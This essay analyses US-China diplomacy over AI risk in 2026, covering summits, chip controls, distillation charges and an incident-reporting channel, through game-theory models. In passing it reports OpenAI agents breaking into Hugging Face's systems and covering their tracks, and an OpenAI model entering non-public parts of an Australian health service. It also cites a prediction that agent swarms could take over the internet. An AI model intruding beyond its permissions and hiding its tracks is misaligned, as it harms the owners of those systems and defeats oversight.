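A more modest bargain would let the leader keep its lead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Each side keeps the pact because it would otherwise lose the other's contribution. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is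 neither too narrow nor too wide.

Anything the leader shares also has to be far enough removed from the technology the laggard has given up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are moderately hostile, the laggard holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help with AI for medicine or electricity grids could be a fair reward for restraint, but if the same methods let the laggard catch up at the frontier, it could lose its reason to hold back.

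## How the United States and China have bargained over AI danger

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments agreed to hold talks on its risks, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government accepted a limit on developing AI. Three days before the November meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

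### Which country has more to lose

Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said that an extinction event would devastate both the United States and China and that terrorists using AI could endanger both, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is.

It is harder to say which country has more to fear from cyberattacks. In the spring of 2026 the newest American models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), an article published the day before the May summit, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of large-scale AI attacks on American banks. It adds that Chinese models will probably soon pose comparable risks. Rivals have reason to play down their exposure when dealing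 with each other, but Bessent was urging American banks to prepare.

Chinese banks and power companies presumably have similar flaws, and less access to the best tools for finding them. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), and US-led controls keep the most advanced chips out of the country. But China's own strong models may be good enough to find most of the same flaws.

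Suppose there is a 20% chance of a wave of AI attacks in which a state would lose 100 units, or only 60 if it had first used the strongest models to repair its systems. If A has those models and B does not, a joint measure that halves the chance of an attack reduces expected losses by 6 units for A and 10 for B. A could remove the difference by giving B access, which would save B 8 units even without the joint measure. But the gap in exposure comes partly from the rivalry itself, because B could also use the models to look for flaws in A's systems, which would make it a stronger rival.

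Bessent argues in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. If he is right, a deal that narrowed the lead would leave the United States more exposed. An American official could then object to China's gains without caring about relative gains for their own sake, which extends Powell's point about force to cyberattacks.

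### Whom each side blames

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 involved American systems. Agents built by OpenAI worked together to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and then covered their tracks. Khalid (2026) points out in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an exercise in June. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

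On this evidence, American companies have caused more of the known incidents, but which incidents are known depends on who discloses them. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer incidents or disclosed fewer.

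American officials complain mostly about copying. The US government has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, usually by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot credits its own design, and Khalid notes that the administration has published no proof. K3 came out on 16 July, fifteen days after Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, and one American researcher said that was too little time to copy it. The timing is a good argument against copying in those fifteen days, but we can infer little from it about whether Chinese companies learned from older American models.

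Distillation is free riding in the everyday sense, because the copier saves on research. But the copier takes capability, which the owner can try to withhold, rather than safety, which would benefit everyone. The American complaint is therefore mainly about losing a lead.

Chinese companies also let anyone, including attackers, download many of their models. Yet Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to counter China. He therefore seems at least as concerned about whose models the world uses as about the danger that open release poses to both countries.

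Some Chinese developers see openness as a safeguard. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a blog post that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He expects his work to destroy his own career, but he continues because he thinks other companies would build the same models if he slowed down (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

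Chinese officials and state media say Americans use safety as a cover for containment. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that they could become another attempt to hold back the country's technology. According to Thorbecke, Xi had said in July that AI must stay under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators claimed the same month that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was pulling ahead. American commentators suspect that China wants time to catch up. Each side can therefore read the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness or a trick.

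Each government also tends to prefer measures that would burden the other more. Suppose that containing agents during tests would burden A by 8 units and B by 4, because A runs more of these tests, and that limiting open release would burden A by 2 and B by 10. Each measure would benefit each state by 10 units.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Containment only** | 2 | 6 | A, if its k is above 0.5 |
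| **Limits on open release only** | 8 | 0 | B, if its k is above 0 |
| **Both** | 10 | 6 | B, if its k is above 1.5 |

The two measures are easier to accept together than alone, because each state's complaint offsets part of the other's. Thorbecke warns against a different package, in which governments would trade promises about AI risks for tariff cuts or chips. The warning is sound for chips, which would strengthen a rival in the field that causes the danger. Tariff cuts are closer to the side payments that brought China and India into the ozone treaty. The greater worry with tariffs is that a trade dispute would then end the safety agreement too.

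### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials held one formal round of AI talks before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. The talks produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the AI talks did not continue.

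At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. By July the governments had announced few details, as Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described the planned meeting as the first official one devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. Bessent would lead the American side. Khalid lists three subjects on the agenda:

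- joint monitoring of cyberattacks that AI directs
- a proposal that laboratories in both countries police themselves and share data on threats
- the American charges of distillation.

China did not publicly offer a clear agenda, so the United States shaped much of the discussion. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, thought this was a mistake and warned that strategic competition could overshadow the shared risks.

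On 12 September, less than two weeks before the Washington summit, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down, and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He therefore asked the US government to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

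A spokesman for China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's two requests are consistent with each other in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader with a larger lead can be more cautious and still stay ahead. If chip controls widened the American lead and the United States used it to be more careful, China would be safer too, but it would be further behind.

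Whether China should accept a joint slowdown alongside US chip controls depends on whether refusing would free it from the controls. Suppose the slowdown is worth 10 to each country and the controls move 5 units of advantage from China to the United States. If the controls apply only if China accepts, the bargain gives the United States 15 and China 5, so China refuses if its k is above 0.5. If the controls will stay in place anyway, the slowdown brings each country 10 and leaves no new gap, so China should accept it whatever its k. Beijing's hostility makes more sense if it hoped to get the controls lifted, or feared that a slower race would give the controls more time to work.

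China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two governments' teams discussed AI before the summit and described their trade consultations as candid and constructive. When the presidents met on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

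Both governments published the results. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The two sides would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has the same main elements but calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the White House, both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

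Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. A month later, he called for the two countries to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide, Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Like Xi, he spoke of a responsibility that comes from being able to help, without admitting fault.

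### The Shenzhen meeting

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions, because American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide". China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither testing nor human control. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced a separate date for the November talks.

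On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Amodei had asked for much the same in September. Trump and Xi were noticeably friendly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but they left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

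Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 20 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed on something more specific, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

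By the end of November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why all three views predict a thin agreement

Suppose an incident channel costs each state 0.1 units a year to run and cuts by half a percentage point the probability of a disaster in which each would lose 100 units. Each state then gains 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 units. States that put the common threat first will sign because the channel makes them safer. States that care about relative gains will sign too, because both gain equally. Free riders will also sign, because the channel works only if both states take part, and a state that stays out gets no warnings.

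The channel would be useful even if AI posed no common threat, because two enemies with no other shared interest would still want to avoid a war that neither had chosen. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel to the Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and fears that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The promise about military decisions was easy to make for another reason. Neither government has given up a weapon or let the other check what its forces do. If letting AI act alone ever offered a large military advantage, a state could break the promise in secret. Bessent said that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Grieco would expect rivals to cooperate on such matters, but they might also do so simply because governments like easy announcements.

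Neither government has limited its most advanced models, opened a laboratory to the other's inspectors or promised to report any particular kind of incident. This gives little support to the hypothesis that a common threat overrides rivalry, but it does not refute it, because the hypothesis applies only to leaders who believe in the danger. Trump has played down the need to slow AI development and expects the United States to win, so his government has not yet faced the choice that the hypothesis describes.

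### Chip sales as a test

Decisions about chip sales are better evidence than talks for telling the views apart, because a government gives something up whether it sells or refuses. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a second-tier AI chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds, but it still barred sales of the best chips.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose selling the best chip would bring A 10 units and B 30, while selling a second-tier chip would bring A 8 and B 14. If A's k is 0, it sells both. If its k is 1, the best chip is worth 10 − 20 = −10 to A and the second-tier chip 8 − 6 = 2, so A sells only the second-tier chip. If its k is above 4/3, it sells neither. American policy after December 2025 therefore fits a government that minds China's gains but will tolerate some of them for money. The free-riding view explains little about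 the controls, since keeping a chip from a rival doesn't shift the work of safety onto that rival.

The chip controls do not show why the United States minds China's gains. Bessent's remarks suggest fear of attack, which Powell's model can explain with a k of 0. A government could also restrict chips to make itself safer in a race, as Amodei recommends, but it would have to use the larger lead to develop AI more cautiously. Anthropic and OpenAI announced slowdowns in September, but Trump rejected calls for his government to slow AI development. This defence of the controls therefore fits the companies better than it fits Trump.

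China's behaviour is harder to explain with Grieco's formula. In the example, B gains more than A from the second-tier chip, so the purchase is worth 14 + 6k to B. The more B cares about relative gains, the more it should want to buy. Yet Khalid reports that the Chinese government told customs officers not to admit H200s and told firms to hold their orders. In November, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". One likely reason is fear of dependence, which Grieco listed among the concerns that Powell's model leaves out. A country that relies on American chips can lose its supply whenever an American president changes his mind. China may also have wanted to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

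Khalid concludes that the restrictions failed to slow China's move to its own chips, while Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. They agree that China turned down American chips when it could have had them. Offering China second-tier chips in exchange for restraint would therefore achieve less than Americans might suppose.

### What Americans say about winning

Trump has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins", and he argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States. In the equal example, a state that takes the safety measure alone loses 1 unit and falls 6 behind its rival. A free rider would object to losing the 1 unit, but Trump objects to falling behind, as he did with the Paris Agreement.

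But his argument is only about the United States acting alone. If China accepted the same restrictions and they affected both countries equally, neither would fall behind, and a wish to stay ahead would be a weak reason to refuse. Trump could have proposed such a deal at any of three summits, but has settled for guardrails that nobody has defined. He may doubt that China would comply. He may also dislike regulation, or listen to companies that do, in which case he talks about China partly because it helps him argue against regulation at home.

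Some Americans also use relative-gains reasoning to argue for the talks themselves. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at a public event in July that Americans learn from dialogue where Chinese AI is going and what its failures are. Without it, she asked, how could they understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it"? She was treating a safety dialogue as a way to gain an advantage over the other participant.

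Chu left that post long ago and was trying to persuade Americans who doubt that talking to China is worthwhile, so her remark doesn't prove what Bessent's team wants. It could still affect the talks, because Chinese officials can read it too. If they expect Americans to exploit what the talks reveal, they will disclose less. Coe and Vaynman found that fear of what inspectors might see prevents arms control in much the same way. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with nonsensitive technical information, which would limit this problem but also how much either side learns.

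### Whether either side leaves the work to the other

In the climate talks, the United States and China argued mainly about who should pay. On AI, American officials accuse China of copying and of spreading dangerous models, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of seeking a monopoly. Neither government complains much that the other spends too little on safety. This counts somewhat against the view that free riding is the main obstacle to cooperation, because free riding should lead to arguments about who pays. But the two governments are not discussing any costly joint measure, so they have had no costs to divide.

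Beijing's response to Amodei is better evidence. Chinese officials and newspapers attacked his essay, and the Global Times was angry about its "containment provisions". A free rider should have welcomed the essay, because an American company was offering to slow down at its own expense. A state reacts this way when it minds a rival's lead more than it values the rival's effort to reduce the danger.

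Chinese safety research does not fit simple free riding either. Thorbecke reports that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. A country waiting for Americans to solve the problem would have less reason to expand this research. However, the number of papers does not measure their quality, and China also needs reliable AI for its own citizens. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects self-interest to drive each country's decisions about safety. Self-interest could lead countries to do useful safety research, but still too little of it.

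Free riding may be easier to see inside the United States. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both slowed their companies' work in September while warning about competitors. Amodei also feared that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Any laboratory that kept working at full speed would have benefited from whatever safety the slowdown produced while gaining ground on the companies that slowed.

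### Whether growing fear has brought cooperation

The common-threat hypothesis predicts that cooperation grows as leaders become more afraid, and the order of events in 2026 fits this. Mythos alarmed officials in both countries in April, and the presidents agreed to resume talks in May. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents became known, the governments added a channel for reporting incidents. Tsinghua CISS argued that the Hugging Face case had made regular contact even more vital.

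Relations between the two countries were also improving in other ways over the same months, though. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they set up a board to negotiate tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, extended their trade truce and agreed to prepare a memorandum on military crises. A common danger does not explain tariff cuts on goods such as holiday decorations. The AI talks may owe as much to this general improvement in relations as to fear of AI. Chip restrictions also grew tighter even as that fear increased.

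The incident channel will be a better test when somebody has to use it. Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory gets into Chinese computers before anyone in China notices. Reporting it would embarrass the United States and might reveal how the agent got in, but it would give China time to respond. A government that feared the danger most would report quickly and in detail. A free rider would accept China's warnings but send few in return until China stopped warning it. A government that cared most about its lead might report the break-in but withhold the method, even if China had always reported its own failures in full.
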